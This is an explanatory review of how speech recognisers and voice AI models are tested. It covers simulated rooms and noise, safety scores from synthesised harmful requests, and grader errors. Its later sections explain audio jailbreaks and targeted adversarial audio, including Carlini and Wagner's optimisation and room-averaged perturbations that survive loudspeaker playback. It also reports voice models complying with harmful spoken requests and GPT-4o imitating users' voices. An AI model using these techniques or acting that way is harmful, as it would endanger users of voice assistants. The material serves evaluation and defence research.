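WildASR simulates its rooms with the image-source method, which calculates each echo off a wall as if it came from a mirror image of the speaker. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FFASR* that this method leaves out the way sound bends around objects, scatters off uneven surfaces and resonates at low frequencies. Their benchmark uses a more detailed simulator. Its recordings are new and kept private, so a recogniser can't have trained on them, whereas WildASR's source recordings are public.

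To check the simulator, Saini and colleagues measured impulse responses in an office, simulated them for the same positions, and applied both sets to the same clean speech. The 15 leading recognisers had an average error rate of 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The paper's 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the real office was probably slightly harder, although the paper describes the remaining differences as roughly zero on average. The gap was as large as 12.7 points for some of the less robust recognisers outside the top 15.

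This is good evidence for one simulator in one office, which the researchers tested with bare walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels. It isn't evidence for the simpler method in WildASR. Most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator.

Even the measured version is partly a simulation, because nobody spoke in the office. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) describes a more direct check. Four people said the same sentences in an apartment and in a studio, and the researchers added the apartment's measured echo to the studio recordings. One recogniser had an error rate of 62.2% on the apartment recordings and 64.7% on the simulated ones, and a better one had 39.8% and 41.1%. These recognisers are very old, but the close match suggests a measured impulse response captures most of a room's effect on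 the average error rate.

Comparisons that don't match the speakers and sentences give much less consistent results. *Deep Learning Based Dereverberation of Temporal Envelopes for Robust Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that one system's error rate in the REVERB challenge, a public test of speech recognition in echoing rooms, was 14.7% on real recordings and 6.5% on simulated ones. The two sets came from different collections, so the echo may not explain the gap.

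Simulated noise can be harder for speech recognition systems than real noise. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 existing systems on CHiME-4, a collection of real and simulated noisy speech. Ten made more errors on the simulated part, and the average error rate was 8.1%, compared with 6.3% on the real part. On a newer collection of their own, GPT-4o's transcription model had an error rate of 13.2% on real noisy clips and 45.8% on simulated ones, while Kimi-Audio had 35.1% and 14.6%. A developer would choose GPT-4o based on the real clips but Kimi-Audio based on the simulated ones. Differences in wording and noise level may explain part of this reversal.

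Average error rates can also match closely even when different sentences fail, as *Synthetic Twins* found for the stock voice with an added recording channel. People tend to raise their voices in noisy places, and noise added to a recording afterwards can't change how the person spoke.

Test designers can also remove some of the natural speech they wanted to keep. Saini and colleagues discarded 311 of their 1,200 recordings because of mispronunciations, hesitations, missing words or recording faults. This gave them accurate transcripts and a clear comparison between rooms, but the remaining speech was more fluent than that of ordinary users.

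### One distortion at a time

WildASR applies each distortion separately so that a developer can tell which one caused an increase in errors. But someone calling from a car may have noise, echo and a compressed telephone signal all at once. If noise alone adds 5 percentage points to the error rate and echo alone adds 5, the two together might add 10 points or 40. To find out, a tester needs four versions of the same recordings:

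interaction = E(both) − E(noise) − E(echo) + E(neither),

where E is the error rate. A positive result means that the combination does more harm than the separate effects would suggest. Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. With five distortions, each either absent or at one of three strengths, every recording would need 4⁵ = 1,024 versions.

Xie and colleagues argue that tests of isolated distortions don't prepare recognisers for real environments, and they built 54 plausible combinations for training. Whisper Large V3 had a higher error rate on real recordings with echo (25.3%) than on real recordings with mixed distortions (8.9%), so the strength of a distortion can evidently matter more than the number of distortions. However, the recordings were different, so this comparison doesn't measure how distortions interact.

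FFASR combines echo with noise, and its results separate recognisers that perform almost equally on clean speech. The 15 leading systems had error rates of 3.8% to 5.4% on the clean recordings and 28.4% to 57.0% in the noisiest simulated rooms. Two small versions of Whisper reached 117% and 137% in those rooms because they filled stretches of noise with repeated phrases or invented sentences. The benchmark doesn't test noise without echo, so it can't show how much of the increase in errors comes from combining the two.

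### Accidental errors and chosen errors

In one WildASR clip with noise gaps, a recogniser transcribed "gaziantep", the name of a Turkish city, as "geyve tepe". In errors like this, nobody chooses the wrong words, which depend on the recording, the noise and the patterns the recogniser learned in training. An attacker who wants a smart speaker to unlock a door needs one particular wrong transcript, and a high error rate is almost no guide to how often that transcript would appear. Loud noise may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the speaker from working.

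An attacker could exploit an accidental error if it were repeatable. Suppose a certain hum reliably made a recogniser leave out the word "don't". To find this fault, a tester would have to play the same hum over many voices and sentences and count how often "don't" disappeared. An overall error rate wouldn't isolate the fault, because it combines this deletion with every other mistake.

A model that handles ordinary noise well may still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. Shah and colleagues also tested adversarial perturbations computed separately for each clip. These raised the error rate of a large Whisper model by 53.6 percentage points and that of a large wav2vec 2.0 model by 31.1, although Whisper had performed much better under the ordinary distortions. The perturbations were untargeted, so they made the transcripts worse without steering them towards particular words.

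## Safety tests of voice models with synthesised requests

A voice model that recognises every word of a dangerous request still fails if it answers the request. Chatbot developers already had large collections of written requests that a model should refuse, along with harmless ones that it should answer. When they added speech to their models, the easiest way to test safety was to convert those requests to audio with a speech synthesiser.

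Safety tests of voice models check whether the model complies with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones, which testers call over-refusal. A safety score means little without an over-refusal score, because a model that refused every request would never comply with a harmful one.

### From a written request to a graded answer

The conversion has five steps, and each can change the score for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

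| Step | What the tester does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Picks written requests that someone could plausibly say | Dropping code, formulas and long prompts changes the difficulty of the test |
| Synthesise | Turns each request into an audio file | The synthesiser garbles the word that makes the request dangerous |
| Collect | Gives the file to the model and saves the answer | The model might answer differently next time, or a separate filter might cut it off |
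| Transcribe | Converts the spoken answer to text | The transcript omits or adds words |
| Grade | Has a person or program judge the answer | The grader mistakes confusion for compliance, or an apology for a refusal |

Suppose the written request is "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" If the synthesiser drops the word "neighbour's", the model may suggest calling a locksmith or trying the back door. A grader who sees only the written request might mark that answer unsafe, although the model never received the dangerous question. Synthesis errors can also improve the model's score. If the clip is unintelligible and the model replies "Sorry, I can't help with that", the grader will probably record a correct refusal.

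### The GPT-4o evaluation

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an early example of this kind of testing, on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI converted existing safety tests to speech with its own synthesiser, Voice Engine, and graded transcripts of GPT-4o's spoken answers with the classifier it used for written answers. The share of answers that were not unsafe was 0.95 with text and 0.93 with audio. The share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse was 0.81 with text and 0.82 with audio. OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over well from text to speech.

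The two-point drop in safety may be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, but suppose there were 500 in each form, all independent. The 95% margin on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/500 + 0.93 × 0.07/500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. The results would then be compatible with anything from a 4.9-point loss of safety in audio to a 0.9-point gain. Getting the margin down to one point would take about 4,300 requests in each form. Rounding adds some uncertainty too, since published scores of 0.95 and 0.93 could hide a difference of anywhere between one and three points. And if the drop is real, it isn't trivial: unsafe answers went from 5% to 7%, an increase of 40%.

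OpenAI could have narrowed the margin of error without new tests by comparing the text and audio answers to each request, since it made the audio by converting written requests. For example, 500 requests might produce 25 unsafe answers in text and 35 in audio, with 20 requests failing in both. The results would then differ for only 20 requests, 15 failing only in audio and 5 only in text. The margin on the two-point difference would fall to about 1.7 points, making chance an unlikely explanation. If no request failed in both, the margin would be about 3 points. Readers can't tell from the published averages which case is closer to the truth.

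An appendix to the card gives a different set of scores, which are higher and show no loss in audio. The newer GPT-4o model scored 0.99 for safety with text and 1.0 with audio. For avoiding over-refusal, it scored 0.89 with text and 0.91 with audio. Audio also matched or beat text in all six of the more serious categories, such as self-harm instructions and extremist propaganda. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two tables differ. Both are consistent with its claim that refusals carry over to speech, but only the first shows the model being slightly less safe with audio. Even a score of 1.0 doesn't rule out failures. If the model failed on none of 100 requests in a category, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

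### Twenty-seven voices

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4o treated speakers differently. Voice Engine generated requests in three of the product's own voices and in voices based on samples from 27 English speakers of different genders and from a wide range of countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the 27 voices than with the product's own, but the difference was not significant. Its refusals did not vary noticeably between voices.

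Voice Engine produced the test speech from samples of 27 people's voices, although the card calls the results "human voices". The Turkish recordings showed that such clones reproduce only part of what makes a person hard to understand. Twenty-seven voices are also too few to reliably reveal a rare problem. If one speaker in 30 had a voice that weakened the model's refusals, a random sample of 27 would miss all such speakers about 40% of the time.

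OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits. It notes that formulas, code and text that relies on visual layout are hard to read aloud, and that an apparent model error may come from the synthesiser. It also warns that synthesised requests may leave out the intonation, emotion, background noise and overlapping speech of real use. A transcript of the answer also can't show an odd sound effect or a change of voice.

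Some risks of voice models aren't covered by any written test that could be converted to speech. For example, testing whether GPT-4o would identify a private person by voice requires a voice sample. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, and its rate of correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the released one. Its rate of correct compliance with acceptable requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 0.70 to 0.83.

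### What the human testers noticed

OpenAI also hired more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave before its release. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They tested the model in four phases from March to June 2024. In the last phase, 65 of them held real-time conversations with it in the iPhone app, so they could interrupt it and change tactics in response to its answers.

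Red teamers and OpenAI staff noticed that the model's safeguards seemed weaker when the input audio was poor quality, noisy or full of echoes, or when the model was interrupted while speaking, whether deliberately or not. OpenAI describes this evidence as anecdotal and gives no figures. Clean synthesised requests include none of these conditions, so the score of 0.93 is not evidence against the effect.

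The failures the red teamers found can't be used to estimate how often the model fails, because people trying to break a model focus on where it seems weakest. The failures are more useful for deciding what to measure next, and OpenAI built several of its quantitative tests from the red teamers' findings. To measure the effect of echo on refusals, a tester could run the same set of requests with and without echo, as the speech-recognition benchmarks do for word error rate.

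### Recordings of real users in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI published two sets of safety results for GPT-Live, the successor to Advanced Voice Mode. One set started from recordings of users who had agreed to share their conversations. For the other, OpenAI generated requests from its safety policies and had a synthesiser read them. The scores below are for the main model and its predecessor in the six categories that both sets cover. Higher scores are safer.

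| Category | Real users, old model | Real users, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

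The new model gained an average of 22 points across the six categories on the synthetic requests, but only 4 on those from real users. For emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, the score rose by 19 points on synthetic requests and fell by 6 on real ones. OpenAI says the fall isn't statistically significant, but a developer with only the synthetic set would have reported a clear improvement.

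The difference in voices may have little to do with the difference in results between real conversations and synthetic requests. OpenAI explains that the real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pressing the model, whereas the synthetic requests are deliberately clear cases. It cautions that strong results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use. To isolate the effect of the voice, OpenAI would need to have a synthesiser read the users' own words.

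It is unclear whether GPT-Live received the users' recordings or only transcripts of them. OpenAI writes that it transcribes the recordings, generates the model's response and then evaluates that response. If the model received only the transcripts, the test used text input with realistic wording. For the synthetic set, OpenAI states explicitly that the input was speech.

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for both sets, so neither set can be used to estimate how often GPT-Live gives unsafe answers in practice. OpenAI also built the real-user set around cases that its older voice models handled poorly, which lowers those models' scores. A new model that failed just as often, but on different requests, would look like an improvement.

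OpenAI again used internal and outside red teamers, this time on the model without the product's extra safeguards, such as monitors that can interrupt or end a call. Their topics included childlike voices, impersonation and distorted audio. OpenAI says later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but publishes no numbers from them.

### When refusals disappear in speech

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o found at most a small difference between text and speech. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found very large differences in some other models. The benchmark contains 6,783 spoken instructions in eight tasks. People recorded 1,753 of them, all for question-answering and reasoning tasks. The safety task uses 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, all converted to speech with Google's synthesiser.

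The table shows how often each system refused the same requests in text and in speech. The last column is each system's average score out of 5 on simple spoken questions, as judged by a language model.

| System | Refused in text | Refused in speech | Quality of spoken-question answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 | 96.5% | 98.1% | 4.53 |
| Cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o | 98.3% | 98.3% | 4.80 |
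| GPT-4o-Audio | Not tested | 98.7% | 4.78 |
| DiVA | 99.2% | 98.3% | 3.67 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7% | 96.7% | 3.74 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.9% | 57.5% | 2.32 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.4% | 37.1% | 1.95 |
| VITA | 95.2% | 26.7% | 3.38 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5% | 11.4% | 3.70 |

LLaMA-Omni, the most informative case, refused nearly all requests in text and almost none in speech, a gap of 87 points. With 520 requests, that gap is too large to be chance. Bad synthesis can't explain it either, because the first cascade, which uses the same version of Whisper and the same Llama model that LLaMA-Omni was built from, refused 98.1% of the same clips. The dangerous words were therefore recoverable from the audio, and the Llama model could refuse them. The way LLaMA-Omni connects speech to its language model evidently made the safety training ineffective for spoken requests. A developer who tested it only with typed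 requests would have missed the problem.

The low scores of the Mini-Omni models are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains one of a list of set phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot". Any other answer, including nonsense, counts as a failure to refuse. Mini-Omni scored only 1.95 out of 5 on simple questions, so some of its failures may have been irrelevant rambling, which is unhelpful but not dangerous. This explanation is much less plausible for LLaMA-Omni, which scored 3.70.

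The models tested are mostly small open models from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what a current commercial model would do. AdvBench is also public and widely used, so newer models may have learned to refuse its particular requests.

### Human and synthetic speech in VoiceBench

Chen and colleagues compared human and synthetic speech on one of the ordinary tasks, CommonEval, which has 200 questions recorded by volunteers on their own devices. They had a synthesiser read the same questions and scored six systems on both versions. All six scored higher on the synthetic speech. Five gained 0.21 points or less on the five-point scale, but VITA rose from 2.15 to 3.21. Only DiVA and LLaMA-Omni swapped places in the ranking.

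Agreement on individual questions was weaker. The Spearman correlation between a system's scores on the human and synthetic versions ranged from 0.39 for VITA to 0.71 for the cascade. As with word error rate, synthetic speech predicted which system was best more reliably than which questions a system would get wrong. Individual failures matter more for safety, since a developer has to find and fix each one.

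VITA's refusal rate for human speech is unknown. The model might understand fewer harmful requests in human speech than in synthesised speech, and so give fewer useful answers to them. It might also miss the words that should trigger a refusal.

Accents are a particular concern because OpenAI relied on 27 cloned voices. Chen and colleagues tested systems on recordings of people with 11 accents and on synthetic speech in four. In both cases, systems did worse with less common accents such as Indian English, but the loss was greater with real speakers. The researchers suggest that synthesisers pull accents towards standard English. The two tests used different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that tests with cloned accents understate the problem.

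The synthesised instructions were also checked by hand, a precaution that other results in the paper support. Deliberately adding mispronounced words to ordinary requests lowered the six systems' average score by 20%, while grammar mistakes lowered it by less than 3%.

### Noise, tone and tools

*Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark based on 360 human recordings from television programmes and Common Voice, but all the speech in the final version is synthetic. Many of the recordings were unclear because of the speakers' accents, pace or articulation, so the researchers had Microsoft's synthesiser read the transcripts slowly and clearly. They then made altered versions with slightly different wording, a mismatched emotional tone or background music, audible noise, or sounds outside the range of human hearing. The paper's total of 1,680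 attack samples includes the 360 unaltered baseline samples.

The Chat-Audio Attacks benchmark tests whether a model's answers still make sense when the audio is altered. It doesn't test whether the model refuses harmful requests, because the researchers excluded sensitive topics. The coherence of GPT-4o's answers, as graded by another copy of GPT-4o, fell from 4.45 out of 5 on the clean clips to 2.57 with natural sounds such as wind and birdsong. An opposite emotional tone lowered it only slightly, to 4.35. The fall with noise fits the red teamers' impression that poor sound changes GPT-4o's behaviour, but it doesn't show that noise makes the model comply with harmful requests.

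*VoiceAgentBench* (2025) tests voice assistants that can operate other software, and it includes safety. It has more than 6,000 synthetic spoken queries in English and several Indian languages. Most test whether the assistant picks the right tool and fills in the right details, sometimes over several steps. The safety part tests whether it refuses adversarial requests and unsafe combinations of tools. The same questions about cloned voices and clean sound apply here, and they matter more because a misheard name could send money to the wrong person.

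Grading an assistant that uses tools takes more than reading its reply. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of voice-agent tests, points out that an assistant can choose the correct tool when it shouldn't have acted at all, and that silence doesn't prove that nothing ran in the background. An assistant might say "I can't do that" after it has already sent the payment. Some newer benchmarks covered in the survey, such as VAmoS, therefore inspect the database after the conversation.

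### Checking the graders

Most of these tests use a program to judge the answers. VoiceBench searches them for refusal phrases from a list, which takes little computation and gives the same result every time. But this method would count "Sorry, I cannot recommend this, but here are the steps" as a refusal, and it could miss a refusal worded unusually.

Chen and colleagues did validate their other graders. Three people rated 150 answers, 50 from each of three question-answering tasks. On the two tasks with five-point scores, automatic and human scores had a correlation of 0.92. On the third, the two automatic methods agreed with people on 92% and 94% of answers. These are good results, though the researchers picked answers evenly across the range of scores, which tends to give a higher correlation than random sampling. None of the 150 answers came from the safety task, so the check does not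 support the refusal rates.

Yang and colleagues had five students rate answers alongside the GPT-4o grader. The students and the grader both ranked GPT-4o first on the clean clips, so the grader's bias towards its own model wasn't the only reason for its ranking. On answers to noisy clips, the students gave GPT-4o an average of 3.27 for coherence, while the automatic grades averaged about 2.98. The paper compares averages, which can be close even when the grader and the students disagree about many individual answers.

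Yang and colleagues' third measure was the word error rate between a model's answer to the clean clip and its answer to the altered one. This metric can be very misleading, because two good answers to a question can have hardly any words in common. GPT-4o's rate was above 100% in every condition, while LLaMA-Omni's was as low as 37%. By that measure LLaMA-Omni was far more robust, yet for most kinds of altered clip the students preferred GPT-4o's answers.

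Transcription errors can also affect how spoken answers are graded. OpenAI graded transcripts of GPT-4o's speech, and *μ-Bench* (2026), which tests how 13 voice agents handle several users at once, uses a language model to judge Whisper transcripts of the agents' speech. Whisper sometimes outputs sentences that nobody spoke, as the tests with inserted noise showed. VoiceBench avoids this problem by grading the text that the models produce directly, but it doesn't check the speech a user would have heard.

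A voice model's logged transcript can differ from its audio. In an unverified *Bug Report* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that the voice model gpt-realtime-2 sometimes broke into nonsense unrelated to its task. The transcript stopped mid-sentence where the nonsense began, although the listener heard all of it. If that account is right, a grader using only the transcript could pass an answer that a listener would have failed.

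Some failures do not appear in transcripts. During testing, for example, GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI built a separate classifier to detect departures from the approved voice. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, the classifier detected every meaningful departure, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct.

Grading errors alone could produce a gap as small as the one in the GPT-4o card if transcription mistakes made the automatic grader wrongly mark an extra 2% of the audio answers as unsafe. To rule this out, someone would have to listen to a sample of the spoken answers and compare their own judgements with the grader's, separately for text and audio.

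### One attempt or twenty

A safety score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows, as the jailbreak study with 392 responses per request showed. If the tester counts a request as a failure when any attempt gets an unsafe answer, a model that answers 5% of independent attempts unsafely will fail on 64% of requests after 20 attempts at each (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Attempts are rarely independent, though. If the 5% average came from one request in 20 that always works and 19 that never do, trying each 20 times would still succeed on only 5% of requests. Real models probably fall between this case and full independence, so a tester has to measure the 20-attempt rate rather than calculate it from the one-attempt rate.

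Someone who keeps retrying a request can vary more in speech than in text, because the same words can be spoken in a different voice, accent or mood. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 100 synthesised requests and used a language model to grade the responses. The average success rate was 0.071 for direct requests and 0.458 when a request counted as successful if any of its many spoken variants worked.

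Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a grading mistake makes a request count as a failure. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe, at random, then about 18% of requests that got only safe answers will count as failures after 20 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁰). A tester who reports an any-of-20 rate should therefore have a person check the answers the grader marked unsafe.

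## Attack audio computed for a model, from file to loudspeaker

The spoken requests in safety tests mean the same thing to a person and to the model. An attacker can also compute a sound that people hear as music, noise or a harmless sentence but that a speech recogniser transcribes as a command. Researchers usually develop these sounds as files, but to affect a smart speaker, a sound must still work after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.

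### Finding a small change that produces a chosen transcript

Suppose a recording says "what a lovely day" and an attacker wants the recogniser to write "unlock the front door". The attacker can search for a series of numbers to add to those that make up the recording. The added series is the adversarial perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, treat the search as an optimisation problem:

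minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ.

Here x is the original recording, δ the perturbation and t the target transcript. The first term is the sum of the squares of δ's values, which keeps the perturbation small. The loss ℓ is large when the model is far from producing t, and c sets the weight of the loss relative to the first term. τ limits how loud the perturbation can be relative to the recording.

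For the loss, they take the probability that the model gives to the target transcript and use its negative logarithm:

ℓ(x + δ, t) = −log P(t | x + δ).

They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which gives every character a probability 50 times a second. The recogniser merges repeated letters and drops blanks, so many character sequences reduce to the same phrase. P is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences.

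A program calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the recording would make the target more probable, and adjusts all the numbers slightly. After many rounds, it lowers τ and continues until it can't find a quieter perturbation that works. The program has to trace the effect of each adjustment through every stage of the recogniser, so the attacker needs white-box access.

Attackers without that access can compute the sound on a different model and hope it also works on the target, or search by trial and error. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) reports 87% success for targeted attacks made without knowing the model's parameters or design. The target was a speech classifier, which only chooses a label, so there were far fewer possible outputs than in an attack on a full transcript.

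Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. In all 1,000 cases, the output matched the target exactly. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels below the recording, so its peak amplitude was about 3% of the recording's. At the loud end of their 95% interval, the perturbation was 15 decibels below the recording, and its peak amplitude was 18% of the recording's.

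*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) states that people could easily hear the perturbations in existing targeted attacks. Its method hid the perturbation beneath louder sounds in the recording, and the speech recognizer still transcribed the attacker's chosen sentence every time.

The same approach made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with a louder perturbation (20 decibels below the music). Making it transcribe speech as silence took the smallest perturbation, more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech. It is therefore easier for an attacker to make a voice system miss a sentence than to make it transcribe a particular command.

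### What playback does to the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner state that their perturbed audio stops working after a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone records it, and that it therefore poses a limited real-world threat. Their 100% success rate applies only to files. They do not say how many times they tried playback, but they expected later researchers to solve the problem.

If h is the room's impulse response and n the background noise, the microphone picks up roughly

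y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ + n,

where ∗ is the convolution that adds the echoes. The recogniser can usually still transcribe the echoing speech, h ∗ x, because its training included speech from many rooms. But the attacker chose δ for its effect on the model, and h ∗ δ is a different series of numbers that may have no such effect. A small loudspeaker also weakens some frequencies, and the microphone adds its own distortion. The recording may start a few thousandths of a second earlier or later than the file, so the recogniser divides it into frames at different points.

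Carlini and Wagner report that random noise too weak to affect the transcript of normal speech could undo their attack. They could make a perturbation that survived such noise, but it had to be about 10 decibels louder. One that survived MP3 compression had to be about 15 decibels louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude.

To prepare a sound for playback, researchers simulate many rooms while computing it, and minimise the average loss over all of them:

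minimise the average over h and n of ℓ(h ∗ (x + δ) + n, t).

A perturbation that works in all the simulated rooms is more likely to work in a real one. Qin and colleagues tested their sounds with simulated distortion and describe this as progress towards physical attacks. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses random echoes and noise in the same way to compute music that makes a system produce chosen translations, and also plays the music through real equipment.

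Some earlier attacks worked over the air. One, Hidden Voice Commands (2016), turned commands into sounds that people hear as noise. It targeted Google Now and the open recogniser CMU Sphinx, according to tables in Bispham's thesis. CommanderSong (2018) hid commands in music and attacked the open recogniser Kaldi. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) classifies it as a physical attack with white-box access. An attack on Kaldi is easier to prepare than one on a commercial assistant, because anyone can download Kaldi and inspect it.

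### Nonsense words on Google Assistant

Bispham's nonsense-word experiments let us follow a set of attack sounds from the file to the loudspeaker and then to human listeners. She didn't need access to the system's internals. A program changed the opening consonants in a command to make rhyming non-words, and a synthesiser read them aloud. For example, Google Assistant transcribed "smots kai spaim" as "what's my name", after provisional transcripts that included "some months cause pain".

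A recogniser is biased towards likely sequences of words, which can help the attacker. "Grurn thight voo" became "turn light blue", but "skurn thight voo" became "screen side view". Recognising the first word as "turn" evidently made the rest of the command more likely.

In the pilot experiment, Bispham first tested imitations of the wake phrase "Hey Google" and of six commands separately, as audio files. She stopped after finding 15 working imitations of the wake phrase and three of each command except "who am I", for which she found none. She then played every combination of the 15 wake phrase imitations and 15 command imitations from a smartphone to a microphone.

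| Test in the pilot | Tried | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Wake phrases, as files | About 200 | 15 |
| Commands, as files | About 2,000 | 15 |
| Wake phrase and command together, played aloud | 225 | 4 |
| The 15 working wake phrases, as files six months later | 15 | 7 |
| The 15 working commands, as files six months later | 15 | 7 |
| The commands that had failed, as files six months later | About 2,000 | 40 |

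Only 4 of the 225 combinations (1.8%) worked over the air, and those four did not work reliably when replayed. The tests also used different synthesisers, espeak for the files and Amazon Polly for the sounds played aloud, so some of the failures may be due to the change of voice.

All four successes also began with the wake phrase "tay dooble", which was paired with 15 commands. The other 14 wake phrases failed in all 210 of their combinations. The wake phrase was therefore probably the main obstacle, and testing only the commands as files would have missed it.

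In the main experiment, Bispham used Polly throughout and built heavily altered commands from slightly altered ones that had already worked, which raised the success rate considerably. Of the 662 commands with every word replaced, 286 (43%) worked as files. Over the air, she tried five phrases in which every word, including the wake phrase, was nonsense, and none triggered the command. Four partly altered phrases worked, three for "what's my name" and one for "turn on light". The thesis reports this as 4 out of 40, or 10%, but its table contains only 35 different altered phrases, which would make the rate 11%.

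Few listeners understood the sounds. In the pilot, 19 people gave valid answers about 12 of the successful clips, according to the thesis (the earlier paper by Bispham and colleagues gives 17). Three recognised "turn on light" in one clip each, and nobody recognised the wake phrase. Eight heard no meaning in any clip. In the main experiment, listeners judged the completely altered phrases to have no meaning in 29 of 30 cases.

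The phrases that worked over the air in the main experiment were easier to understand, because they kept some real words. Six people heard each of the two most heavily altered phrases. None identified the whole command, but listeners picked up part of it in 7 of the 12 judgements. With only six listeners per phrase, the test would have a 9% chance of finding nobody who recognised the command even if a third of the population could. People might also notice a synthetic voice speaking gibberish even if they had no idea what it meant.

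### Physical tests on newer models

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) tests eight open audio language models and reports results at several distances. In one kind of attack, the user tries to get an answer to a harmful request. In the other, someone else plays a sound just after a user's ordinary question to make the model give a fixed refusal. The physical tests took place in a 10 by 4 metre room, with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and people talking outside.

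In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make speech recognisers produce any wrong transcript. They convert speech into a model's internal representation, change that representation slightly, and convert it back into sound, rather than adding noise to the recording. For the physical test, they made attack versions of 100 utterances by three people, played them through a loudspeaker, and recorded them with smartphones.

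| Test | System | Distance | Surroundings | Number of attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bispham, pilot | Google Assistant | Not reported | Smartphone playing to a USB microphone | 225 phrases | 1.8% triggered the command |
| *AudioJailbreak*, harmful requests | Qwen-Audio | 2 m | Noisy room | 10 per request | 88% of requests worked at least once |
| *AudioJailbreak*, forced refusals | Eight open models | 1 m | Noisy room | 10 per question | 78% of attempts, 99% of questions at least once |
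| *AudioJailbreak*, forced refusals | Eight open models | 2 m | Noisy room | 10 per question | 60% of attempts, 81% of questions at least once |
| *AudioJailbreak*, forced refusals | Eight open models | 3 m | Noisy room | 10 per question | 37% of attempts, 60% of questions at least once |
| Liao and colleagues | A speech recogniser | Not reported | Indoors, phone facing the loudspeaker | 100 clips | Word error rate of 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech |

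The percentages for forced refusals, averaged over the eight models, fall steeply with distance. Retrying also helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With an independent 37% chance of success per attempt at 3 metres, the attack would work at least once in ten attempts on about 99% of questions (1 − 0.63¹⁰). The actual figure was 60%, so the attack kept failing on some questions even when it was repeated.

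Over-the-air success depended on the loudspeakers' position as well as their distance, which a single success rate would not show. With both loudspeakers 1 metre from the microphone, the attack on Qwen-Audio worked at least once for every question when the loudspeakers were on opposite sides, but for only 70% of questions when they were on the same side.

These results leave little doubt that simulating rooms works. Without it, the forced-refusal attack on Qwen-Audio failed completely over the air, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

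However, a real victim would probably notice the attack. The physical tests used an undisguised version, which for forced refusals began as a spoken instruction telling the model how to reply. The paper's disguised versions, which use music or sound effects, did well as files, but the distance results don't include them. Forcing a fixed refusal is also much easier than triggering a command with consequences, such as a payment.

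The attack by Liao and colleagues is harder to hear. Ten volunteers compared clean and altered clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. People who transcribed the altered speech got only 5.5% of words wrong. The attack could ruin an automatic transcript of a meeting, but it can't make the recogniser write a particular command. The researchers call the physical test preliminary and leave other rooms, distances and noise levels to future work.

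Other recent tests use easier conditions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that verify a speaker's identity, placed the microphone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio. This setup helps the researchers compare equipment, but a smart speaker across a kitchen would receive a much weaker and noisier sound.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) studies a situation closer to everyday use, where the attack sound plays while the user is talking to an assistant that can operate other software. The attacks include distorted speech, whispers, unusual dialects and foreign languages. The benchmark has 2,160 computer-generated clips. Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's instruction in 69% of cases on average, in a simulated environment that recorded which tools it tried to use. The researchers caution that a real product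 might not carry out the same actions.

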